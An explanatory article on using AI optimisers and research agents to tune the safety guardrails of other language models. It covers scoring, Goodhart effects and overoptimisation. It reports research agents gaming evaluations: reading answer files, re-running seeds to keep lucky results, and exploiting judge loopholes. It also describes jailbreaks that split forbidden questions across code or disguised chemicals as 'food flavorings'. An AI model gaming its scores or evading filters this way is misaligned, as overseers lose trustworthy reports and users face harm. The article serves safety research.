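# AI systems that optimise the guardrails of other AI models

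## What guardrails are and how another AI system can tune them

A guardrail is any measure that limits the harmful output of an AI model. Most guardrails today protect large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some people ask these models for working malware or help with a chemical weapon, and a capable model can often supply it. Developers respond with written safety instructions, filters that block some requests and replies, and training that teaches the model to refuse such requests. Until recently, people adjusted nearly all of these measures by hand. Researchers are now having other AI systems do part of this work. These systems propose a change to a guardrail, test it, and keep it if a safety score improves.

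### One request on its way through

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a program that locks every file on a stranger's computer until the owner pays. Before passing this request to the model, the application adds safety instructions as part of a "system prompt" that the user normally never sees. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) wrote four such passages, two against malware and two against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safety rules. A developer can reword these passages, or switch them on and off, without changing the model itself.

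An input filter then reads the request. Safety filters are classifiers that read a request, a reply or both, and block what they class as harmful. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, sort the filters in use into small classifiers trained on labelled examples, language models specially trained to enforce a fixed list of policies, and general-purpose language models given written instructions to answer "block" or "allow". (The "judge" in their title is a filter of this third kind. Below, "judge" means the model that grades test replies.) When a new type of attack appears, developers must label new examples and retrain a small classifier, but for an instructed model they only need to rewrite a paragraph, although small changes in wording can shift its decisions. An activation probe needs very little extra compute because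 it is a small classifier whose input is numbers that the protected model already computes while processing the request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed new versions of this existing technique at Google DeepMind to guard the company's Gemini models.

Many filters produce a number, often an estimated probability of harm, and block the request when that number passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests and more legitimate ones. The names of settings can be confusing, since Abdulkadir's "strict" setting blocks only from 0.8 upwards and therefore blocks less than the "mild" setting, which blocks from 0.5. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose their thresholds to match the refusal rate they would accept, which was 0.1% of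 the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A filter that returns only yes or no has no threshold, so it has to be tuned through its instructions or its training data.

If the filter lets the request pass, the protected model may still refuse it, because its developer trained it to. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes two common methods for this training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate replies, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. In adversarial training, developers write attacks and train the model to refuse them. Developers can adjust the training examples, their proportions, and technical settings such as the size of each learning step. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it replies. This is the deepest change available,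 but many product teams cannot make it because they rent the model as a service and have no access to its weights.

The output filter comes last and checks the reply before the user sees it. It has the same adjustable parts as the input filter, and it can catch harm that was not apparent in the request. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it, so that an input filter received only harmless fragments. Other attackers had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", which got past a filter that checked only the reply. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the request while the model is still writing.

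Developers increasingly combine these layers so that a harmful request succeeds only if every layer fails to stop it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) conclude from this that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model inside it. An optimiser may adjust one layer or several, but the effect on the outside world depends on the system's final reply.

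### Why developers want to automate the tuning

Hand-tuning is slow and hard to reproduce. According to *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), to correct a single fault by training, a person had to identify the fault, define the desired behaviour and build a dataset, often repeating this cycle several times. Abdulkadir describes small groups of practitioners who adjust prompts and thresholds informally and end up with brittle settings that others cannot replicate.

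Cost is another reason to automate this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the cost of running one of their AI research agents at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, argue for automating alignment research in general on the grounds that there are more promising directions than people to pursue them.

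Even a carefully tuned guardrail may need retuning within months, because attacks change and new uses bring new risks. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced study that collected over 60,000 successful prompt injections, which are attacks that slip instructions to a model to get past its safeguards. François and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping safety tools up to date among the main complaints of developers who build on openly available models.

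### The loop

Automated tuning repeats a short cycle:

1. The optimiser, which is the AI system or search program that makes the changes, proposes one: a new sentence in the safety instructions, a different threshold, another batch of training examples.
2. The test software applies the change to a copy of the guarded system. For a change to the training data, this means retraining the model.
3. The guarded system answers a set of test questions, some harmful and some legitimate.
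4. A judge, usually another AI model, labels each reply as harmful, safe or wrongly refused.
5. A formula turns the labels into one number, the safety score.
6. The optimiser keeps the change if the score has risen and discards it otherwise, then starts again with the results so far in hand.

This method is called hill-climbing because each change it keeps is an improvement. Real systems vary the last step, and many keep a pool of good candidates to build on instead of a single best one.

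People set the goal and limits of the optimisation loop but do not take part in it. They decide which harms count, choose the test questions, instruct the judge, set the scoring formula and forbid some changes. The optimiser optimises only the resulting score, which is a proxy for safety and can rise without safety improving.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues had clearly separate roles. People picked ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as giving in to jailbreaks, and checked the public tests for each. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were the optimisers, and small open models such as Phi-4-mini were the protected models. A separate evaluator scored the retrained models, but only those whose code a monitoring model had approved. Abdulkadir's much smaller set-up used one classifier as both the filter and the judge. If this classifier fails to recognise an attack, the attack gets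 through the filter and is also scored as safe.

### Three kinds of optimiser

Optimisers differ most in how much they may change. The narrowest kind searches a list of settings written by a person. Abdulkadir's four safety passages, each on or off, and three filter modes (no filter, mild and strict) give 2⁴ × 3 = 48 combinations. A grid search tests them all. Abdulkadir also used Optuna, a standard search program that picks the next combination based on earlier scores. It ran 24 trials on ten prompts from each of three datasets, and Abdulkadir then re-tested the best five combinations on fifty prompts from each. A person could read all 48 options beforehand, so such a search can't produce much of a surprise.

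A language model can also rewrite prompts without a list of options to choose from. In the more elaborate of the two methods from Jawad and colleagues, the model makes up to two rewrites per round. In one, it starts from a prompt that already meets the safety limit and tries to make it block fewer legitimate requests. In the other, it starts from a prompt that does not meet the limit and tries to make it catch more attacks. For each rewrite, the model receives the old prompt, its current rate of missed attacks, the permitted rate and a few examples that the old prompt got wrong. The same approach works on program code. Kramár and colleagues gave a simple probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly modifies the best programs found so far. AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 versions.

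Research agents have the most freedom. These are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, including writing code and running experiments. They can design the training data and method, and so change the protected model's weights. The A3 system of Zhang and colleagues starts from a single example of bad behaviour. One agent hypothesises which kinds of request trigger the behaviour and has 20 harmful and 20 similar but harmless requests written for each hypothesis. A second agent repeatedly retrains the model, adjusting the mix of examples and the technical settings after each result. Chen and colleagues also let the agent choose the method, but limit each attempt to about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Agents seem to use this freedom mainly on the data. *AutoSFT* (2026) reports that agents with control of the whole training process converge on training from example replies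 and spend most of their effort revising the examples.

Giving agents more freedom also leaves people with more to check. Chen and colleagues' agents produced far too many methods for anyone to verify by re-running them, so each agent had to write a short paper on its method before training began and could not change the paper once the results came in.

### Why one rate is not enough

Two rates describe most of what a guardrail does. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or attacks that result in harmful help. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system blocks or refuses. Either rate is easy to reduce to zero if the other is ignored. For example, a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but a false-positive rate of 100%.

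The practical effect of a filter's detection and false-positive rates depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, and that 100 of the 1,000,000 requests it receives are harmful.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 legitimate requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

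The filter blocks more than 50 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stops. If an optimiser found a version that caught 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate ones, it would stop four more harmful requests and block about 5,000 more legitimate ones. That may be a good trade if the four requests concern biological weapons and a terrible one if they concern rude jokes. No formula can settle this unless people first decide how much each kind of error matters. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because a filter that blocks nothing handles about 99.99% of these requests correctly, while the filter in the table handles only about 99.5% correctly.

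Training involves the same trade-off. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) retrained two small Llama models on the prompts that most often drew harmful replies from them. Attack success rates fell from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%, but refusal of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. A false-positive rate depends on which legitimate requests are tested, and these were deliberately difficult, so the figures do not mean that the models refused most ordinary requests.

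An optimiser still needs a rule for ranking candidates, and there are two usual ways to get one from several rates. One is a weighted sum, in which a gain on one rate can offset a loss on another. When Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their probes, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because a filter should almost never interrupt normal use. They gave less weight than either to false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, which look like attacks. Abdulkadir's sum combined attack success on malware and jailbreak prompts, harmful replies to harmless prompts, and delay. It had no term for wrongful refusal, so a system that refused everything would have scored very well.

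The alternative is a hard limit. Jawad and colleagues write the task as

maximise *U*(*p*) subject to *R*(*p*) ≤ *α*

where *p* is the filter's instruction text, *U* the share of legitimate requests that pass, *R* the share of attacks that the filter misses, and *α* the highest miss rate that the developer will accept. No amount of convenience can buy a breach of *α*. Zhang and colleagues likewise aimed for the lowest false-positive rate among models that misbehaved on fewer than 5% of harmful queries and lost no more than 1% on tests of general ability.

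Chen and colleagues had to combine several safety tests for each kind of misbehaviour. For each test they computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together before taking a root. A method that scores 0.9 on two tests and 0 on a third has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent cannot make up for neglecting one test by doing well on the others.

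### Which questions the optimiser may see

The development set consists of test questions that the optimiser can use repeatedly to score its candidates during the search. After hundreds of attempts, some candidate will do well on those questions partly by luck, or because it suits them in particular. People therefore keep back a holdout set, which the optimiser never uses, only to check the final choice. Both sets are separate from the training examples. Zhang and colleagues put 70% of their generated material into training and 20% into a development set of the same kinds of request. The remaining 10% was a holdout set of clearly different kinds of request, which tested whether a correction carried over to unfamiliar cases.

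A holdout set no longer provides an independent check once researchers use it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues let their agents optimise against three to five sets of tests per misbehaviour and did not tell them about a further set. They then chose the leading method that did best on this hidden set for their later trials. They therefore treat the hidden set as part of the selection and use Petri, a program that holds simulated conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour, for the final check, since its results had played no part in the choice.

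## The conditions under which a better safety score means a safer system

A holdout set exposes a candidate that did well on the development questions by luck, but not a judge that wrongly scores a certain kind of reply, because the judge will make the same mistake on fresh questions. Several other conditions must hold before a rising score means less harm. Comparing the developer's real goal with the score the optimiser works on makes them easier to see.

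### The goal and its stand-in

Let *g* stand for a complete guardrail, with its instructions, thresholds, filters and training. The developer wants to

minimise *H*(*g*) subject to *F*(*g*) ≤ *φ* and *C*(*g*) ≤ *c*

Here *H* is the harm the guarded system causes in use, *F* is the false-positive rate among real users, *C* measures monetary cost and delay, and *φ* and *c* are the highest values of *F* and *C* that the developer will accept. Nobody can compute *H* because it depends on future requests and on what people do with the replies. The optimiser instead uses *Ĥ*(*g*), the share of harmful test requests for which the judge labels the reply harmful, and a similar estimate of *F* from legitimate test requests.

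Suppose the optimiser replaces guardrail *a* with guardrail *b*. Put *H* on the same scale as *Ĥ*, and write *E*(*g*) = *H*(*g*) − *Ĥ*(*g*) for the harm that the measurement misses. Then

*H*(*a*) − *H*(*b*) = [*Ĥ*(*a*) − *Ĥ*(*b*)] − [*E*(*b*) − *E*(*a*)]

The real improvement is the measured improvement minus any growth in the unmeasured harm. So a score can be badly wrong and still useful, as long as it is wrong by about the same amount before and after the change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes the limiting case, where a score that exceeds the truth by a constant still ranks every candidate correctly, so selecting on it does no damage. The score becomes misleading when the search favours changes that increase its error.

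The error can grow at any step between harm in the world and the final number, which gives most of the following conditions:

1. The score must track harm. If a rude joke counts as much as a recipe for nerve gas, an optimiser can remove ten jokes, let one more recipe through and report progress.
2. The test questions must resemble future use, for legitimate requests as well as harmful ones.
3. The judge's mistakes must not depend on what the optimiser changes.
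4. The optimiser must not be able to alter the evaluation, which includes the test files, the judge's instructions and the code that computes the score.
5. There must be enough questions for real differences to stand out from luck.
6. The search space must contain a better guardrail, and the search must be able to find it.

If there is no better guardrail to find, running the optimiser mostly wastes money, but if any other condition fails, the score can rise while the system gets worse.

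The demand on the judge is weaker than it may sound. Let *h* be the true share of harmful replies, *s* the share of harmful replies that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly labels harmful. The measured rate is

*Ĥ* = *sh* + *f*(1 − *h*)

If the judge flags 80% of harmful replies (*s* = 0.8) and 5% of harmless ones (*f* = 0.05), a true harmful-reply rate of 10% measures as 12.5% and a true rate of 5% as 8.75%. Both measurements are wrong, but the better guardrail still gets the better score, and always will while *s* and *f* stay fixed and *s* is larger. That can fail if a new guardrail changes the form of the harmful replies. If it leads the model to present harmful help as a fictional story, and the judge recognises only 40% of harmful replies in that form, a true rate of 12% measures as 9.2%. Compared with the guardrail whose true rate was 10%, the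 score is more than three points better even though the system is more harmful.

Adding judges does not necessarily solve this. Wahi points out that a whole panel can share a preference, such as for long answers or familiar phrasing, and that repeated optimisation against the same panel can expose its shared blind spots. Evaluators can detect memorised cases by using new questions with the old judge, and tricks that work on only one judge by using a new judge on the old questions.

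If one optimiser's search space includes everything in another's, the best guardrail in the larger space is at least as good. Wahi proves that the largest gap between score and actual safety is also at least as large there. A list of 48 settings may contain no good guardrail. An agent that can write any training data can probably find both a good guardrail and many ways to fool the judge, and the size of the space does not determine which it will find first.

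Tampering is the easiest of these problems to prevent by engineering, because an agent that cannot open the answer file cannot copy from it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that agents read the answers in early runs without a sandbox.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In guardrail tuning, the regularity is that systems with good safety scores tend to cause less harm. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break such a link.

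Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Their model is *M* = *G* + noise, where *M* is the measure and *G* the goal. Anyone who picks the highest *M* picks partly for high *G* and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed and independent, the share of an apparent advantage that is real is

Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(noise))

If the true failure rates of a batch of safety instructions have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, and test noise has one of about 1.2 points, real differences account for 1/(1 + 1.44), or 41%, of the variance in scores. An instruction that looks 3 points better than average is therefore really about 1.2 points better. The developer still gains by choosing it, but less than expected. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this seems to be the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since a developer can discount each score for the expected luck.

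In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Suppose that in ordinary replies a long warning nearly always accompanies a refusal, and the judge has learned to use long warnings as a sign of safety. An optimiser that keeps lengthening the warnings may produce a model that writes a page of them and then supplies the malware. The judge did well on every reply that people checked because none of those replies combined pages of warnings with malware.

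Causal Goodhart arises when the optimiser changes a sign of safety without changing what makes the system safe. Well-trained models often name the policy under which they refuse, so mentions of the policy correlate with safe behaviour. Instructing a model to mention the policy in every reply adds mentions without changing how safely it behaves. Manheim and Garrabrant also count direct manipulation of the measure as causal Goodhart, such as a teacher changing grades. An optimiser that edits the file of test results is another example.

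Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Attackers who learn that a developer tuned a filter on English prompts can write in a language that the developer neglected in testing. The second party may also be the developer's own agent. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes how French officials in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. An agent rewarded for fewer "harmful" labels could similarly choose to reduce the labels instead of the harm.

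More test questions reduce regressional error but do little about the other three mechanisms, because long warnings that fool a judge on a test of a hundred questions will fool it as easily on a test of ten thousand.

### How too much optimisation undoes its own gains

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect that the adage describes. They studied reward models, which score a language model's replies by predicting what people would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the "gold" score. They used its labels to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

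They used two methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the model's weights. Either way, the gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

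*R* is the gain in gold score over the original model. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's replies have shifted from those of the original. *α* reflects how much real gain each unit of distance brings at first, and *β* how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. Both differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the proxy and its training data.

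For best-of-*n*, the formula puts the peak at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and all the gain has gone by *d* = *α*/*β*. With the made-up values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, these distances are 2 and 4. Since *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which here is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, the peak comes at about 150 replies and the gain disappears only at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues used data from up to 1,000 samples to predict results for up to 60,000.

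Larger proxies and more training data made the decline gentler. Penalising the model for moving far from its original version had only the same effect as stopping early. Retraining the proxy on fresh labels should help more. If people do this *k* times during optimisation, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of *βd* log *k*, though Gao and colleagues derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. They attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart and warned that their models were too weak to show the adversarial kind. That warning matters more now that the optimiser may be an agent that writes its own code. Their work concerned the quality of ordinary replies, so its coefficients do not transfer to guardrails, but it is reasonable to look for the same rise and fall there.

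Later work has extended the pattern and shown where it fails. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that optimising the measure further becomes useless for the goal if very large errors are rare enough, but harmful if the error has a long tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a version of this theory that does not assume independence.

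Optimising a proxy score can make a system worse even if the score is wrong only at the top of its scale. In simulations, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used a proxy that matched the true reward everywhere except among its highest scores. The true reward still fell once *n*, the number of candidate replies, grew large enough. A less greedy selection rule avoided much of the loss, with a gain of about 10% in one setting where only the top 5% of replies had wrong scores. But choosing how greedy to be requires some independent measure of the true reward, which developers usually lack.

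Keeping the optimised system close to the original limits how much the average scoring error can grow. If the error on any reply lies within a range of width *M*, the average error can grow by at most *Md*/√2, where *d* measures the distance between the two systems. But limiting how many words an optimiser may edit does not limit *d*, because one sentence can change a model's behaviour completely. Small changes can also make a system worse. Wahi worked through an artificial system with five possible outputs and a true average reward of 0.31. When the scoring flaw favoured two rare, poor outputs, a restricted, prompt-like adjustment raised the true reward to 0.60. When the flaw favoured the most common output, which was worthless, the same kind of adjustment cut the true reward to 0.04, while the score was 0.87.

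It matters a good deal where a judge's flaws are. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether one can predict which flaw a model will exploit. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as its only source of reward. Beforehand, they had made the model prone to 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each kind, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it, and called the product its exposure. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the loophole with the highest exposure. The loophole the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs.

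In these experiments, the more accurate of two judges was exploited more often. It agreed with the correct labels on 97.9% of a standard test, against 93.3% for the other, but on hard problems the model learned to fool it in all three runs, against one of three for the other. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will withstand optimisation. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where an accepted fake was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward. By analogy, an optimiser may be most likely to game the score when honest improvements have become scarce, though the study did not test guardrails. Without the planting, empty answers made up 19 of 174,760 replies, and no exploitation appeared in 300 training steps. A research agent that deliberately tries out ideas may find exploits without planting.

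### Why the best of many candidates looks better than it is

Selection produces misleading scores even when the judge is perfect and nobody cheats. Suppose an optimiser produces 150 candidate guardrails, every one of which truly fails against 5% of attacks, and tests each on 338 questions. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 338) ≈ 0.012, or about 1.2 percentage points.

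An average candidate fails on about 17 questions. Among 150 candidates, the luckiest typically fails on only about seven, a measured failure rate of 2%. The search has more than halved the measured failure rate without making the system any safer.

| Candidates tested on 338 questions | Average measured failure rate of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 3.3% |
| 150 | 2.2% |
| 2,500 | 1.4% |

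Every extra candidate is another chance of an unusually lucky result. The bias keeps growing, though slowly, as candidates are added, roughly as the standard error times √(2 ln *N*), where *N* is the number of candidates. Real improvement stops once the search has found the best guardrail available, and after that a longer search adds mostly luck. Testing on more questions reduces the bias. With 3,380 questions, the best of the 150 candidates would appear to fail about 4% of the time.

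This is close to a real case. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of their study, that their agents' best result is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores and therefore "biased upwards". The calculation above treats each candidate's luck as independent, but real candidates answer the same questions and often resemble one another, which makes the bias smaller. However, a hill-climbing optimiser builds each new candidate on earlier lucky ones, so it can accumulate changes that suit those particular questions. Some agents also exploit luck deliberately. Wen and colleagues caught theirs re-running methods with different random seeds and keeping the best result.

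Tuning on test questions may often do only modest damage. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, van Gemert (2026) tuned the technical settings of models directly on the test questions of several standard benchmarks. Scores rose misleadingly, but frequently by less than other sources of noise. The search often chose the same model as it would have with separate questions, and the ranking of models hardly changed. This is reassuring for a developer who only wants to know which of two guardrails is better, but it helps less with a hard limit. A developer who will accept a 3% failure rate needs to know whether the true rate is 2% or 5%, which a correct ranking does not show. Technical settings are also a narrow search space compared with everything an agent can write.

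How fast a test loses its value depends on what information the optimiser gets from it. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 90% of a developer's training ideas produce a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but any misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. If the developer trains the model to pass the test, nearly everything passes, and the chance that the result is aligned stays near 10%. If the developer uses the test only to accept or reject finished models, 9% of attempts are aligned and pass (0.1 × 0.9), and another 9% are misaligned and pass (0.9 × 0.1), so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

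Hill-climbing falls between the two. The optimiser accepts or rejects whole candidates, but each result shapes the next proposal, and some methods, such as the prompt-rewriting one by Jawad and colleagues, also show it examples that the last candidate got wrong. The more detail the optimiser receives, the closer the search is to training on the test. This is a reason to keep a final set of questions that gives the optimiser no feedback. Those questions must also be new to the models involved, which outsiders can rarely check. *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* found that developers published the overlap between training data and test questions for only 9 of 30 language models.

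### Attackers who respond to the guardrail

A sample of last month's requests can predict next month's if the people sending them don't change their behaviour, but attackers see which requests fail and try something else. The mix of future requests therefore depends on the guardrail. Replacing guardrail *a* with *b* changes both how the system responds and what people send it, and a test set collected under *a* measures only the first effect.

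If a filter stops 98% of the attacks in a large and varied test, an attacker who keeps drawing new attacks at random from the same range has a 1 − 0.98^*k* chance of getting at least one through in *k* attempts. That chance is 64% after 50 attempts and 87% after 100. These figures assume that the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. An attacker who notices what the successful attacks have in common needs fewer attempts, and if one publishes a working method, other attackers will usually use it, even though the filter missed only 2% of attacks in the test.

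Manheim and Garrabrant describe the problem with a simple model in which the defender's measure is the goal plus an error, *M* = *G* + *X*. An attacker sees the measure and then chooses its actions according to *X*. Future cases therefore cluster where the errors are, although the defender had hoped the errors would be spread more or less at random. Testing on a larger sample of old requests gives a more precise estimate of performance on old requests, but the defender needs to know about the new ones. For the same reason, a statistical certificate that limits a prompt's miss rate on requests like those in the test does not cover attackers who have switched to other kinds of request.

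The filter is still useful. If the service closes an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker who learns nothing from those attempts has about an 18% chance of getting through per account. To reflect this, the safety score would have to measure how often an attacker succeeds when they can see the system's responses and have a stated number of attempts. The result would still apply only to attackers about as skilled as the simulated one.

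### Whether choosing the measure is the hard part

Despite these difficulties, Chen and colleagues argue that developers should leave guardrails to an automated optimiser for failures that researchers already know how to measure. Public benchmarks exist for jailbreaks, deception and many other faults, and a shortage of researchers' time holds up progress. They also consider this work comparatively safe to automate, because a benchmark objectively measures whether a fix works. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers are dangerous on tasks that people find hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement lets errors through.

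According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI can improve itself. They fear that humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust", in the words of Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The article describes Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, as hopeful about building a model that does alignment research as well as people and that they trust more than themselves.

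"Objective" is slightly too strong a word for the benchmarks in the study by Chen and colleagues. Some use fixed rules, but in others a language model grades free-form answers, with all the problems of judges described above. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, their gains did not generalise. The main experiments used several benchmarks for each fault, and those for jailbreaks covered three forms of attack: a string of adversarial text added to the request, a role-play persona, and a rewording. The results are good evidence that agents can raise a well-built score, but they do not show how many faults have such a score.

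Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought thinks choosing the measure is often the hard part. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, which runs experiments towards a given aim; conceptual research, which works out what to aim for and how to measure it; and direct work, which makes a particular system more aligned. Guardrail tuning involves all three. An agent searching for training methods that raise a benchmark score is doing empirical research, and one that adjusts a product's filter is doing direct work. Deciding which replies count as harmful is conceptual research.

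Researchers usually design benchmarks as part of their empirical work. Cotton-Barratt calls this "often the hardest part of it", but classes it as conceptual work when he considers automation. Agents will soon be able to run experiments in large numbers, because the skills required are largely those that AI companies are already automating for other reasons. Conceptual work lacks a clear signal of success for an agent to optimise. He concludes that if agents can run large numbers of experiments before they can do conceptual work, better specifications of what to measure become more valuable.

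Wen and colleagues, who have built such systems, write that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise against without overfitting. A commenter on the LessWrong post *broadening the training set for alignment* calls measurement and the holdout set "the whole hard part".

The two positions are closer than they look, since Chen and colleagues limit their claim to well-measured failures and leave the choice of benchmarks to people. Work on guardrails probably involves both well-measured failures and ones that can't yet be measured. Resistance to publicly known jailbreaks can be measured today, so an optimiser can reasonably work on it. There is no test set for attacks that nobody has invented yet, and a developer who treats a score on known jailbreaks as an estimate of resistance to new ones will be too confident.

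Rerunning the optimiser is a poor way to check whether a safety score is sound. The post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that the scores agents optimise often fail to capture the intent of the task, and that independent reruns converge on the same strategies and the same failures. Runs that agree may therefore all have found the same flaw in the score.

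## Experiments that tune prompts, thresholds and filters around a fixed model

The experiments that need the least computation leave the protected model's weights alone and change only what surrounds it, such as its safety instructions, its filters and their thresholds. Each trial requires little more than running the test questions. The smallest of these studies includes figures detailed enough to show how a safety score can go wrong without anyone gaming it.

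### A search over 48 settings

Abdulkadir ran the study in 2025 as part of a master's degree. The protected model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The filter was a public classifier that scores the request together with the reply, and it replaces the reply with a standard refusal when the score reaches the threshold. Each combination of safety passages and filter mode faced 50 requests for malicious code, 50 well-known jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless requests, all from public collections. The search then minimised

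score = 0.4 × malware success + 0.4 × jailbreak success + 0.1 × harmless requests flagged + 0.1 × delay

with every term normalised. "Flagged" here means that the classifier labelled the final exchange harmful. These are some of the 48 results:

| Safety passages | Filter | Malware success | Jailbreak success | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 48% | 98% | 42% |
| None | Mild (0.5) | 44% | 90% | 22% |
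| None | Strict (0.8) | 38% | 90% | 32% |
| All four | None | 50% | 96% | 32% |
| All four | Mild (0.5) | 40% | 90% | 22% |
| One jailbreak, one malware | Mild (0.5) | 40% | 90% | 20% |

The filter lowers the measured rates and adds only about 0.1 seconds to the seven to nine seconds that the model needs for a reply. But the ten-point drop in malware success that Abdulkadir cites, from 48% to 38%, is unreliable. It comes from the strict filter, which blocks only a subset of what the mild filter blocks and so should not do better. Averaged over all the combinations of passages, malware success was about 50% without a filter, 47% with the strict one and 43.5% with the mild one. This is the order expected from the thresholds, and the strict filter's average benefit is only about three points. With 50 questions, the standard error of each rate is about 7 points, so one row of the table can easily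 mislead.

The evidence for the safety passages is weaker still. Abdulkadir concludes that passages and filter together give the best behaviour on harmless requests, citing the 22% for all four passages with the mild filter, but the mild filter alone also gives 22%. The lowest figure in the grid, 16% for three passages with the mild filter, differs from that by three replies. Without a filter, adding all four passages left malware success about the same.

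Abdulkadir's main claim is that the search program found settings as good as the best in the full grid with roughly a tenth of the evaluations. The 24 fast trials used 30 questions each, or 720 graded questions, compared with 7,200 for the grid. Re-scoring the five finalists on all 150 questions adds another 750, which brings the total to 1,470 and reduces the saving to about fivefold. The reported eightfold saving in time probably leaves out the re-scoring, since each question takes about equally long at either stage.

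There is also no comparison with random choice. Picking 24 of the 48 combinations at random would include at least one of the best five 97.5% of the time. Ten questions per dataset might not be enough to identify it, though, because the standard error at that size is about 16 points. The best combinations are also nearly tied. When delay is ignored and the weights are applied to the raw rates, at least six combinations, including one with no safety passages, are within 0.006 of each other at the top. A single extra malware reply labelled harmful worsens a score by 0.008, which is more than that gap.

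### Refusals that may have counted as successful attacks

Jailbreak success was 90% in 14 of the 16 combinations with the mild filter and 88% in the other two, even though this filter replaces every reply that the classifier scores at 0.5 or above. Abdulkadir takes this to mean that simple reminders and a general-purpose classifier cannot fully protect the model.

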